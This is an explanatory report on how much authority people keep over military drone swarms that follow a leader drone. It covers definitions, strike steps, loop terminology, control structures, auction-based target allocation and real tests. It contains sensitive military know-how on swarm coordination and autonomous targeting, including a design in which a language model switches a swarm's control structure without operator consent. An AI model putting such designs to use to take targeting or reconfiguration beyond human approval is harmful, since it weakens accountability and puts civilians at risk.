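# Human authority over military drone swarms that follow a leader drone

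## Drone swarms and the meaning of human authority over them

A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate towards a common goal, so a person can command the group without steering each drone. In some designs, a leader drone finds or assigns targets, and the other drones, called followers, act on what it sends. Militaries are interested in swarms largely because the drones are cheap and, by dividing the work among themselves, let a small crew put many aircraft over a target at once. Individually flown drones would each need a pilot.

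Human authority over a swarm is a person's power to decide whether it uses force, against what, and within what limits. A pilot who flies one armed drone exercises that power directly, watching a video feed and choosing when to strike. A swarm's operator, who gives it orders and can change or stop them while in contact with it, exercises that power less directly. The operator makes some choices in the order before launch, others may need approval during the flight, and software makes the rest. This division varies between swarms, and much of the dispute over these weapons is about which divisions are acceptable.

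### What makes a group of drones a swarm

There is no generally agreed definition of a drone swarm. *Robotic Swarms*, a brief from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), offers a working one: a system of several robots that coordinate their actions to reach a goal together. Two drones could be enough, as long as information passes between them and changes what they do. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, uses the same criterion and calls an attack by many drones without that internal coordination a "proto-swarm". By this test, three drones that divide three targets among themselves are a swarm, but a hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots are not.

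Drones that follow a leader may not count as a swarm under some engineering definitions. Verbruggen notes that many roboticists would reserve the word "swarm" for groups without a central planner and call a group with one an ordinary multi-robot system. Writers on military policy usually call both swarms. UNIDIR, for example, lists the leader-follower model among the ways a swarm can coordinate. In this model, the followers track the leader's path, or the leader assigns each of them a task.

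A different approach defines a swarm by what an observer can see. NATO had no official definition when its affiliated Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) took up the problem. JAPCC's *Defining the Swarm* (2022) proposed one that covers any formation of multiple entities showing coordinated behaviour towards an objective. It leaves out how the entities coordinate, because a defender watching drones approach cannot tell. That makes sense for air defence but is little help on human authority, where the question is whether people or software are doing the coordinating.

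In Operation Spider's Web, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked four Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia in wooden cabins on trucks. The SBU says it hit 41 aircraft. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* cites the raid as an example of drones that need not communicate with one another. *Zelenskyy on Ukrainian operation targeting aircraft in Russia* (Tyshchenko, 2025) reports that the president said that evening that the raid had used 117 drones, with a corresponding number of operators. Burak Oktenli, in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), gives a figure of roughly 100 drones, reportedly with one pilot each, and calls the raid a feat of coordination rather than of machine autonomy.

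The head of the SBU, Vasyl Malyuk, told journalists that the pilots came to a control point and each received one specific aircraft as a target, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025). So people assigned the targets, and no drone's flight depended on what another drone was doing. By the definitions of UNIDIR and Verbruggen, this was a very large coordinated attack and not a swarm.

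In Operation Spider's Web, each drone had its own pilot, who controlled it through Russian mobile phone networks, but some of the links dropped. According to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, some drones that lost their signal switched to a pre-planned route with the help of AI, and their warheads detonated automatically on contact with a specific target. In CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar thought that AI had probably assisted the targeting but found no public confirmation of autonomous strikes. The two accounts are compatible if Malyuk's description also holds for the drones that lost contact, meaning that a person had already picked the aircraft and software finished the flight.

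Real swarms are also in use in Ukraine, but with far fewer drones. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes squads of armed drones that use software from the US-based startup Swarmer to determine among themselves which will attack first and when. In Spider's Web, a person made the equivalent choices for every drone.

### The steps of a strike

Most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on two functions, selecting a target and engaging it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses NATO's procedure for planned attacks to explain what selection involves. Staff officers locate and describe candidate targets, then check how accurate and current the intelligence is. A review establishes whether each candidate is a lawful target. Planners rank the remaining candidates, and someone approves a final list. Before firing, the crew must still obtain "positive identification",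 which means establishing that the object in front of them is the approved target. If a target emerges too late for this process, a shortened procedure applies the same criteria. On this account, selection narrows the candidates in stages, and a machine could in principle perform any stage.

For a drone strike the sequence reduces to six steps:

1. Search: scanning an area for possible targets.
2. Identification: working out what a detected object is, say a gun or a lorry.
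3. Selection: choosing that object, out of those available, as the one to attack.
4. Approval: authorising force against it.
5. Release: firing the weapon, or committing the drone itself to its final dive.
6. Abort: calling the attack off while there is still time.

A person can hold some of these and not others, and existing weapons divide them differently. The American Patriot air-defence system can select targets by itself, but a person must press a "Confirm" button before it will fire, according to The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*. The person therefore approves targets without selecting them. The Phalanx gun, which protects ships against incoming missiles, has an automatic mode for attacks with more missiles than a person can track. Once an operator switches it on, the system searches, evaluates threats and fires without further input, so the operator decides whether to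 use the mode but not whether to fire at a particular missile. In Spider's Web, people selected each target aircraft in advance and pilots flew drones towards it, but a pilot who lost the signal could no longer abort.

The order of the steps can also change. With a single piloted drone, approval normally follows identification, but a commander can also approve a category of target before anyone has found a member of it. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines a future uncrewed combat aircraft with authority to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone. The commander authorises the mission, and the aircraft later launches missiles at bombers as its software identifies them. Horowitz regards this as an exercise of human judgment for which the commander remains accountable. The decision is human, but it is about bombers in general, and the commander makes it without being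 able to know which bombers the aircraft will meet or what will be near them. Sari makes the related point that selection in such a system is partly human and partly automatic, since a person sets the category of target and the machine finds targets that fit it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public discussion usually reduces human authority over weapons to three labels. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes their best-known definitions, which the advocacy group Human Rights Watch gave in 2012. A weapon with a human *in the loop* selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human *on the loop* selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon with the human *out of the loop* does both with no human input or interaction.

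Applying the definitions requires specifying which loop is meant. Principles into Practice's *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a British training card produced with the government defence laboratory Dstl, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and steers to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but out of it if the loop is the guidance to the target.

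Swarms make this worse because they contain more loops. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, cites Joseph Chapa's example of an imaginary drone swarm that fits all three labels, depending on how one draws the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. The American jurist James Baker holds that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. If a person launches a swarm with one order and it then finds its own targets, that person would be out of the loop by Rasmussen's definition but in it by Baker's. The Netherlands has argued for a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control while planning the attack, but Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reject that view as too permissive.

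The labels also set no standard for the quality of the person's involvement. DiNapoli's example is C-RAM, a US Army gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time before the gun fires that a former operator described the task as nearing the limits of human reaction. That operator is formally in the loop, as is someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, with no other information.

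Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, suggests dropping these terms altogether. Horowitz argues that they imply continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have, and that they conflate the tactical decision to fire at a target with the operational decision to send the weapon at all. DiNapoli also wants to drop them, but in favor of a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", which the US government has consistently opposed. Since both find the terms useless despite disagreeing so much about the remedy, the terms are probably not worth keeping.

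"A human in the loop" could have very different powers over a leader drone and its followers. The operator might approve each follower's target separately, or approve a list of targets and let the leader divide them among the followers. The operator might instead mark an area on a map and authorise attacks on anything of a given type inside it, or approve nothing in particular and watch a screen with an abort button within reach. Telling these arrangements apart requires knowing which step the person decides, when, on what information, and whether they can still reverse the decision.

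### Authority, control and responsibility

Authority, control and responsibility are also often used interchangeably. Authority is the power to decide. Control is the ability to influence the outcome. In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) require enough influence to make a situation develop in the way the controller prefers. Responsibility is being answerable for what happens. When a radio link is lost, a person can lose control of a swarm while keeping authority over it and responsibility for what it does.

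A Spider's Web pilot whose drone lost its signal still had the same orders and target, and so the same authority, but could not control the drone. Conversely, a technician with access to the radio link may be able to redirect a drone without having the authority to choose its target. A person can also remain responsible after losing control. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a drunk driver who may be incapable of steering at the moment of a crash but is still to blame, having chosen to drink while knowing that the drive home lay ahead. A commander who launches a swarm knowing that the link may fail is in a somewhat similar position, although the analogy does not settle how the law would treat the commander.

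The distinction between authority, control and responsibility matters for design because a system can easily leave a person responsible after taking away their authority and control. An operator who must approve targets faster than anyone could assess them has authority on paper but very little control, and will still be the first person investigators question.

International humanitarian law, which governs how war is fought, limits what anyone has the authority to order. The principle of distinction allows attackers to target combatants and other military targets, but not civilian property or civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The principle of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to take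 care to spare civilians. According to the Lieber Institute article, these principles bind a commander who uses a drone swarm exactly as they bind one who orders an artillery strike.

### A test case

The following case is invented so that the report can apply each later concept to the same facts.

A commander sends a leader drone and eight followers against an enemy artillery battery of eight guns. The operator has approved the battery as the target. The swarm may attack only inside a box four kilometres on each side, and only for 30 minutes.

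| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Approval | The operator approves the battery from an image that is ten minutes old |
| Minute 0 | The 30-minute period begins |
| Minute 12 | The link to the operator fails |
| After minute 12 | Civilian trucks enter the box |
| Minute 30 | The permitted period ends |

When the link fails, 18 minutes of the permitted period remain, and the operator can no longer send the swarm any order, including an order to stop. The facts do not specify how the leader divides the guns among the followers or what the drones' software does without a link, because real designs differ on both.

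## Four ways a swarm reaches a decision

In the test case, the operator approved eight guns and left the software to divide them among eight followers. How the software does this depends on the swarm's control structure, which determines which machine's calculation settles what each drone does. Paul Scharre's *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) described four such structures, which Verbruggen sorts into two groups. In centralized and hierarchical control, a planner assigns tasks. Swarms that use consensus or emergent coordination have no planner, and engineers call them decentralized.

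In *Swarm Robotics*, a longer UNIDIR study, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) distinguish how a human order reaches the drones from how the drones then coordinate, a distinction Scharre's list does not make. A swarm could receive its order through one leader, and its drones could still divide tasks by auction. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli expect real swarms to mix methods, so the four structures are best read as simplified types.

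### From one camera to a group action

Suppose that a follower's camera picks up one of the battery's guns under netting, and that no drone yet has orders to attack it.

Under centralized control, the follower radios the gun's position to the leader drone. The leader's software combines this with reports from the other followers, chooses which drone should attack, and sends that drone an order. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control, where all coordination passes through the tower and the pilots do the flying. A designer could require a person's approval when the leader classifies the object as a gun, when the leader's plan is ready, or just before the chosen follower dives. Approving the plan is easiest here, because the whole plan exists in one computer before any drone acts on it, so a person could review it on one screen and reject it.

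Hierarchical control adds layers between the leader drone and its followers. The eight followers might form two squads, each with a squad leader that answers to the leader drone. The camera report goes to the squad leader and then to the leader drone. The leader drone assigns the gun to one squad, and that squad's leader picks the drone. Each layer is another point at which someone could require approval. But a person who approves at the top approves only "squad two takes the gun under the netting", because the squad leader picks the drone afterwards. The information is also older by the time it reaches the top. Verbruggen notes that reporting a swarm's status through leaders causes delay, especially in hierarchies.

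In coordination by consensus, the follower broadcasts the gun's position to the drones within range. Each drone calculates how well placed it is to attack, the drones exchange these scores, and all apply the same rule to find the winner. A person could approve the gun as a target before it joins the shared task list. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026), a design for search and rescue, separates tasks assigned by the operator from those the drones discover in flight. An armed swarm built this way could hold every discovered task until a person approved it. Approval after the drones have agreed is harder because each drone keeps its own record of which drone won which task, and these records can differ for a while. An operator might therefore approve an allocation that the drones have already revised.

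With emergent coordination, the drones may send no message about the gun. The follower turns towards it, neighbouring drones turn too because their rules keep them close together and flying the same way, and several drones end up overhead. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes the loop behind such movement, in which each drone reads its own sensors, exchanges positions and speeds with the others, calculates the differences, and derives its own steering command. Scharre writes that drones could also coordinate without transmitting anything, by observing one another as birds do or by leaving marks in their surroundings as termites do.

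Software can imitate such marks. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), a drone's claim to a task fades like a scent trail unless the drone renews it. Its neighbours' software uses the faded claim to detect that the drone has crashed.

An emergent swarm has no plan to approve, but a person can approve its rules and operating area before launch. As in the other three structures, a person can also approve each weapon release if a communications link reaches the drone about to attack.

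### An auction among three drones

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced auction algorithms that researchers still extend and test. Each bid is a number that a drone calculates. In the invented example below, three drones bid for three approved guns, using their flight times in seconds as bids. The lowest bid wins, and each drone can attack only once.

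| | Gun 1 | Gun 2 | Gun 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 40 | 70 | 90 |
| Drone B | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Drone C | 80 | 65 | 55 |

Each drone first bids for the gun it can reach soonest. A and B both bid for gun 1, and A wins with 40 seconds against B's 50. C wins gun 3 unopposed. B then bids for gun 2, the nearer of the two guns it has not yet tried, and wins it with 60 seconds. The three flight times total 155 seconds, the lowest possible in this example.

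Suppose drone A fails before any of the drones has moved. Which gun goes on firing then depends on a reallocation rule that an engineer chose, possibly years earlier. If the software reruns the auction from the start, B takes gun 1, C keeps gun 3, and no drone attacks gun 2. If the software lets each drone keep the target it has already won, B stays with gun 2 and no drone attacks gun 1.

The operator who approved the list of guns did not choose which drone would go to which gun. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) explains that a drone in such a system gets a task because its own bid is competitive, and no dispatcher assigns it. This is often harmless. If the drones are identical and the guns stand in an open field, every pairing has much the same effect, and having a person choose would only add delay.

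Which drone attacks which gun matters when the pairings differ in some way the bids leave out. Gun 2 might stand beside a farmhouse, and only drone C might carry a warhead small enough to spare the building. An auction based on flight time would still send drone B. The choice also matters when there are fewer drones than guns, because the auction then determines which guns the swarm attacks as well as which drone attacks each one.

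*Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative* (Guillet, Grand and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in disaster relief. Three robots bid to carry medical supplies to survivors, and here the highest bid wins. A ground robot bids 10, and two drones bid 8 and 6. The operator knows that the building is unstable and that a power line has fallen across the ground robot's route, but the bids reflect neither fact. While the standard algorithm runs, the operator can influence the allocation only by taking back full control of the robots.

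Their solution lets the operator submit a bid on a robot's behalf that takes priority over the robot's own. The operator enters 11 for the drone that had bid 6, and that drone wins. The operator can send the new bid to any one robot, and the normal exchange of bids carries it to the rest. A person can leave most pairings to the auction and still decide the few that matter, as long as they notice the problem in time and can reach at least one robot.

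Auctions also depend on messages getting through. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, simulated six allocation methods for teams of robots visiting known targets. In one test, four robots had to divide ten targets before moving. ACBBA, a method developed from the 2009 auctions, reached a stable allocation in 98 of 100 trials when every message arrived. When half the messages were lost, it found a complete allocation without conflicts in 35 trials, and the allocation stayed stable in only 9 of those.

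Two other methods succeeded in all 100 trials even then. One of them had an advantage because every robot knew all the positions from the start and could calculate the same allocation alone, without allocation messages. For armed drones, a failed allocation could send two drones to one gun and none to another, though every gun attacked would still be on the approved list.

### Speed, messages and points of failure

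Claims about which structure is fastest conflict, mainly because "speed" can mean several things. Scharre expects a central planner to find a good-enough plan sooner, but a decentralized swarm to react sooner to a local surprise, because its drones don't have to report to a planner and wait for a reply. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli measure how quickly a swarm acts on an operator's order, which favours structures that let the operator address all the drones at once. According to *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey of research on very small drones, under central control delay grows in proportion to the number of drones, but it stays constant when drones communicate only with their neighbours. The difference might therefore be small for a swarm of nine drones but large for a swarm of a thousand.

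Scharre also suggests auctions for swarms with low-bandwidth links, but auctions don't necessarily keep message traffic low. In Lott and Honary's simulations of moving robots, the simplest auction needed about 5.2 messages for each step the team travelled, while a method without bids needed about 2.1. All six of their methods were decentralized, so the simulations did not compare them with a central planner.

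A swarm under centralized control is vulnerable to losing its planner. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a remedy in which another drone takes over, such as the one with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest, but this works only if that drone has the equipment to lead. Decentralized swarms have no planner to lose, but they can still depend on particular drones for communication. The review *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) notes that a swarm can split in two if a drone that relays messages fails. Swarms that coordinate without messages are immune to jamming but coordinate less efficiently.

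| Structure | Speed | Communication load | Single point of failure | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | Plans quickly; distributes orders more slowly as the swarm grows | High, and all through one drone | The planner, unless another drone can replace it | High, since one plan exists before the drones act |
| Hierarchical | Each layer adds delay | Spread over several leaders | The top leader, and each squad leader for its own squad | Fairly high, but the choice of drone comes late |
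| Consensus | Reacts quickly; may need several rounds to agree | Depends heavily on the method | None for decisions, but perhaps a relay drone | The rule is known; the result depends on which messages arrive |
| Emergent | Reacts at once; may be slow to find a good solution | Low, or none | None | Better for the group than for one drone |

### Are decentralized swarms inherently unpredictable?

Scharre claims only that the specific actions of an entirely decentralized swarm would not necessarily be predictable in advance. Verbruggen goes further, especially about emergence, which is group behaviour that arises from the drones' interactions without anyone having programmed it into any single drone. Engineers can test every drone separately and still not know how the group will behave, because the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the size of the swarm. Verbruggen also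 cites researchers who think a mission could be difficult to abort once such a swarm starts to behave dangerously.

In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) tested emergent coordination outdoors with ten drones. Each drone adjusted its flight to two neighbours. Two settings, how strongly it matched their direction and how strongly it moved towards them, largely determined whether the group flew as an aligned school or milled about loosely. The drones lined up within about 5 seconds when the researchers sharply raised the alignment setting, but took about 15 seconds to loosen formation when the researchers lowered it. This difference held across trials. After an intruder drone flew at the group, the drones realigned within 5 or 6 seconds.

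So the group was fairly predictable, although no one had planned any drone's path. But small disturbances had large effects in a range of settings between the two patterns, and the real drones reached that range at higher settings than the simulation had predicted. An operator who relied on the simulation could have picked the wrong setting. The experiment also did not test whether the drones could operate without radio links, since a ground station sent them commands and a separate system kept them inside the permitted area.

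Which way a drone flies usually matters less for human authority than what it hits. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 small surveillance drones, planners wanted a flight plan for each drone. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that the planners had to learn to ask for "a box" instead, because the drones worked out their own paths in flight.

The test case also has a box and a list of targets. Eight followers can divide eight guns among themselves in 40,320 ways, but they attack the same eight guns in every case. If one follower crashes, the other seven can attack any of eight possible sets of seven guns, all of them approved. The operator cannot predict which follower will attack which gun, but can predict which objects are at risk, provided the software recognises the guns correctly.

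If the order is instead to attack any artillery in the box, nobody knows in advance which objects the swarm will strike, as in Horowitz's example of the bombers. Central control does not help, because a leader cannot list guns that no drone has found. Uncertainty about targets therefore comes mostly from how the order describes them and how reliably the software recognises them. The control structure still has some effect. When drones search for their own targets, a drone's path determines which objects its camera passes over, so an unpredictable path can lead to an unpredictable target. The time of an attack also affects who is nearby.

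Decentralized designs also differ in how predictable they are. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe one, behavioural control, in which every drone carries a library of programmed behaviours and the operator selects one. They consider it more predictable than other decentralized designs, though it works poorly in situations that nobody programmed for. The label "inherently unpredictable" is therefore too strong for decentralized swarms as a whole, and best fits an emergent swarm ordered to find its own targets.

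### Command at the "edge of chaos"

Hälterlein argues in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Cambridge University Press, 2025) that militaries cannot have the adaptability of swarms without their unpredictability. The argument draws on complexity science, which studies systems whose parts interact so closely that a small local change can have a disproportionate effect on the whole. These interactions let a swarm adapt to unexpected events, but they also make its behavior hard to predict. Too much control from above would suppress the swarm's adaptability, while too little would let it work against its mission.

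According to Hälterlein, militaries are responding with less centralized and less direct command. People set the mission and its limits, and influence the swarm through its rules and settings. This approach aims for what complexity scientists call the "edge of chaos", where a system keeps its structure but remains flexible. Verdoucq and colleagues offer some engineering support for the idea, because in their simulations swarms near the boundary between the two flight patterns recovered faster from an intruder. They also warn that the same sensitivity makes a swarm more vulnerable to measurement errors.

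Hälterlein concludes, more worryingly, that neither a supervising human nor advance programming can eliminate the risk of unintended attacks by autonomous swarms. However, the article's evidence is mostly American doctrine, research papers and statements by officials and manufacturers, which are better evidence of how people intend to command swarms than of how they command them in combat. The article also generally reserves the word "swarm" for groups that organise themselves, so its conclusion does not apply directly to followers that take their tasks from a leader drone.

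Some of Hälterlein's own examples also keep people closely involved. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt, whose study for the RAND Corporation did much to interest the US military in swarming, wanted someone to retain "topsight", an overall view of the operation. CODE, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, had drones recommend joint actions for a supervisor to approve or reject. A commander can give up direct control of the drones' movement and still keep the power to approve force. Scharre imagined dividing control between people, with one setting a swarm's goals and another approving high-risk actions such as the use of force.

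### Swarms that change structure in flight

Scharre thought that the best swarm would use a central planner when it had the bandwidth and make decentralized decisions when it did not. Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues simulated a similar disaster-response swarm in *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation* (2025). The operator sets a task. A large language model monitors battery levels, link quality and the number of drones, and switches the swarm between centralized, hierarchical and "holonic" control, in which drones form teams with their neighbours.

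The switching swarm grew to 126 drones before levelling off, compared with 14 under purely centralized control and 44 under hierarchical control. Purely holonic control also reached 126, but its drones could not communicate until there were 42 of them. These results depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions. The researchers chose the 42-drone threshold and assumed that each drone's communication would use more energy as a centralized swarm grew but a constant amount in a holonic one. A swarm that could pick the best structure at each size was bound to do well, so the simulation is weak evidence about real drones.

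In *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms*, if the radio network splits, each disconnected group elects its own leader and continues with its own copy of the task list. In an armed swarm, two leaders could then assign drones to the same gun, and the operator might be in contact with only one of the leaders.

Changing the swarm's control structure can also remove a point of approval. An operator who has been approving a leader's plans has no single plan to approve once the drones start assigning tasks by auction. In Sadik and colleagues' design, the language model informs the operator when it reconfigures the swarm but does not need the operator's consent. Poor communication is one of the triggers for decentralizing, so the notice may come when the operator is least able to respond. A designer could preserve the approval by keeping it separate from the control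 structure, so that an attack that needed a person's consent before the switch still needs it afterwards.

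## What a leader drone decides for its followers

In a centralized or hierarchical swarm, a leader drone sits between the operator and the drones that carry out the attack. "Leader" can refer to at least four jobs: setting the path that the followers fly, identifying targets, assigning them to followers, and triggering the attack. One drone may do all four, but a designer can split them among several drones or leave some to a person, so the presence of a leader is weak evidence of how much authority a person has handed over.

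| Job | What the leader sends | Example from the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the path | Its own position and velocity | The eight followers fly into the box in two lines |
| Identifying targets | The position and type of an object | There is a gun under the netting |
| Assigning targets | A pairing of drone and target | Follower 3 attacks gun 5 |
| Triggering the attack | A signal or a time | All eight followers dive at minute 9 |

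When engineers call a drone a leader, they often mean only that it decides the path its followers fly. In ArduPilot's drone software documentation, *DroneEngage SWARM*, a leader is the drone at the head of a formation. Each follower has a numbered place in the formation and can lead a smaller group of its own.

Identification can take the most control from the operator, depending on what the operator ordered. In the test case, the operator has approved eight particular guns, so the leader's software only has to match what its camera picks up against that list. If the operator had approved any artillery in the box, the same software would also be choosing what the swarm attacks. Assignment usually matters less, with exceptions such as the gun beside the farmhouse.

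How the leader triggers the attack determines how long anyone can still abort it. If the eight followers attack one after another, an operator who sees the first one hit a lorry by mistake can call off the other seven. If the leader's signal sends all eight into their dives together, the operator will probably learn of the mistake too late to call off any of them.

### The formation rule

In the simplest version of path-following, each follower has a fixed offset from the leader, such as 30 metres behind and 20 metres to the left. The follower's software repeats three steps many times a second:

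1. Add the offset to the leader's reported position. The result is the place where the follower should be.
2. Subtract the follower's actual position. The difference is the error.
3. Fly at the leader's velocity plus a correction proportional to the error.

Written as a formula, the last step is:

follower's velocity = leader's velocity + *k* × error

The constant *k* sets how sharply the follower corrects. If *k* is 0.5 per second and the follower is 10 metres behind its place, it flies 5 metres per second faster than the leader. The correction shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower is still about 3.7 metres behind after two seconds and 1.4 metres behind after four.

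This assumes a drone that can move in any direction. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover or slide sideways, so its software has to plot a short route to the right place and adjust the aircraft's speed along the way.

The rule uses positions, velocities and an offset, none of which describes anything on the ground, so the followers would make the same calculation whether the leader was flying over a gun or a hospital. A person who lets a leader drone set the path has therefore delegated navigation but not the choice of target. A person can also fly the leader by hand, as in some experiments on supervising swarms, and the followers then copy that pilot's steering.

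The leader's path affects what the followers' cameras pass over. But if an order allows the followers to attack whatever they recognise, that order, rather than the formation rule, lets software choose targets.

### From 21 aircraft to 200

*Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an outdoor test of leader-following with 21 small aircraft. The researchers all worked at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. They divided the aircraft into three groups, each with two leaders and five followers. The leaders flew planned paths and had to reach certain waypoints at the same time. Each follower steered to a set position relative to its leader. The software changed the shape of the formation by giving the leaders new paths and the followers new relative positions.

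When the same flight was repeated with 3, 7, 10, 14 and 21 aircraft, their average distance from where they should have been stayed at around 10 metres. That is about half a second of flight at the cruising speed of 19 metres per second. The formation therefore did not become noticeably looser as it grew, at least up to 21 aircraft.

The leaders in that flight did not find or assign any targets. Liu and colleagues tested target recognition separately, with three aircraft that detected an object, combined their estimates of its position and circled it at a radius of 100 metres. They stayed 120 degrees apart so that if a building hid the object from one aircraft, the others could still see it. None of the aircraft attacked anything. The operator could give the group commands from a console, such as to search for a target, and each aircraft also had a separate manual radio link in case of an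 accident.

In January 2026, Chinese state television broadcast details of a much larger test by the same university, in which one soldier controlled more than 200 fixed-wing drones. According to DroneXL (2026), the drones switched between reconnaissance, decoy and strike roles by negotiating with one another. It also quotes a researcher named Xiang Xiaojia, probably the Xiaojia Xiang who co-wrote the 2019 paper. Asia Society (2026) reports that algorithms allocated the tasks. In a swarm like this, the drone that finds targets for the rest could change several times in one flight.

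Chinese developers have also claimed to combine identification with attack, which the 2019 experiment kept separate. In March 2026 footage of a system called Atlas, an engineer announces that the swarm "has autonomously identified the command vehicle" and that an autonomous strike will follow. The shot list in CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) includes an operator at work, so a person may well have approved the strike after the swarm identified the vehicle.

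Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports a further claim by the state-owned electronics group CETC that one person can control 96 drones and that the drones can finish a mission together with no signal. All these claims come from developers or state media describing their own demonstrations. They are decent evidence that large groups of drones can fly and divide up tasks, but poor evidence about which decisions people still made.

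### Who chose the targets in Florida?

On 8 January 2026, troops at Camp Blanding in Florida launched four first-person-view drones, which pilots normally fly by watching a camera feed, towards a column of inflatable tanks. A leader drone guided the other three, which hit three tanks almost simultaneously. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that officials called it the first swarm to strike targets with live explosives on American soil. The test was part of Swarm Forge, a project for which the Pentagon now plans quarterly test events, DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March.

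Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* contains two conflicting accounts of the leader drone's role. The narrator of the Pentagon's video says that "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit" and that the three followers will then attack. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, said that a single human operator designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

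If the narrator's description is literally true, the leader's software both identified and selected the targets, since the followers attacked what it found. The operator would have decided to send the drones against whatever the leader recognised as a target. Any recognition error would have led to an attack on the wrong object, unless someone was watching the video and could intervene. According to Auterion, a person picked three objects and the software worked out how to reach them. If one of those objects had been a bus, the operator would have made the mistake of selecting it.

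Other descriptions mostly fit Auterion's version. In the press release from Auterion (2026), the operator assigns objectives and authorises lethal force, while the software handles navigation, formation, collision avoidance and the final approach. The release does not mention a leader drone. iHLS, a trade site, says the operator selected targets on a screen and every drone ran its own copy of the software, which distributed the tasks. If so, the leader may not have assigned the targets. A defence official told DefenseScoop that a single operator commanded the drones, but did not say whether or how the swarm used AI.

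Auterion's version is probably closer to what happened. The narrator spoke in the future tense and may have been describing the general idea. The two accounts are also compatible if "identify" meant that the leader's camera found the tanks and the operator confirmed them, as it may have. Auterion had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drones' autonomy, since its chief executive was advertising the test with the line "software now decides who brings mass to the fight", but military customers also want to hear that a person is in charge. The explosions can't settle the matter, because an attack on inflatable tanks looks the same whether a person or software chose them. A more informative test would have put a bus among the tanks and recorded whether a person or the software ruled it out.

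### The leader as a camera

During a US Army exercise in Hawaii, Auterion's software worked as the company describes. Kirkendall (2025) writes in *How Auterion’s Nemyx Accelerated Swarming in Days at JPMRC* that an operator found four light vehicles on a drone's video and marked them with a feature called Pixel Lock. The drones then flew to the vehicles and carried out simulated attacks without further input. Kirkendall works for Auterion, but the article includes a screenshot of the operator marking one of the vehicles.

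If a leader drone supplies the image and a human operator selects targets from it, the operator keeps a good deal of authority but can choose only among what the leader's camera shows from its current distance and angle. If the crew of a civilian truck is hidden behind it, the operator will mark the truck without knowing they are there.

Swarmer's software, already in use in Ukraine, has one drone scout while others attack, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025). The operator sets a search area and "commands the drones to attack once the target is located". One drone then identifies the target and plots a route, and the others determine when to release their bombs. A typical mission uses three drones. One officer said his unit had used the system more than 100 times.

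The quoted phrase could mean that the operator gives the order in advance, to take effect when the scout finds something, or that the operator waits for the scout to find something and then gives the order. The difference matters because in the first case the scout's software chooses the target. The order of events in Cherevko's summary suggests the first reading, since the drones "take over" before the scouting begins. But *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes an operator who orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video and can abort them. The drone expert David Hambling gave Forces News a similar description of swarms in general, in which a human commander reviews what the scouts find and decides which targets to attack.

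Swarmer's software might support both ways of working, so what the leader decides could differ from one mission to the next. On the podcast The Vertical Space, Swarmer's chief executive defined swarming as drones collaborating on goals "that humans set or another drone set". A leader that sets goals for other drones does much more than provide a view.

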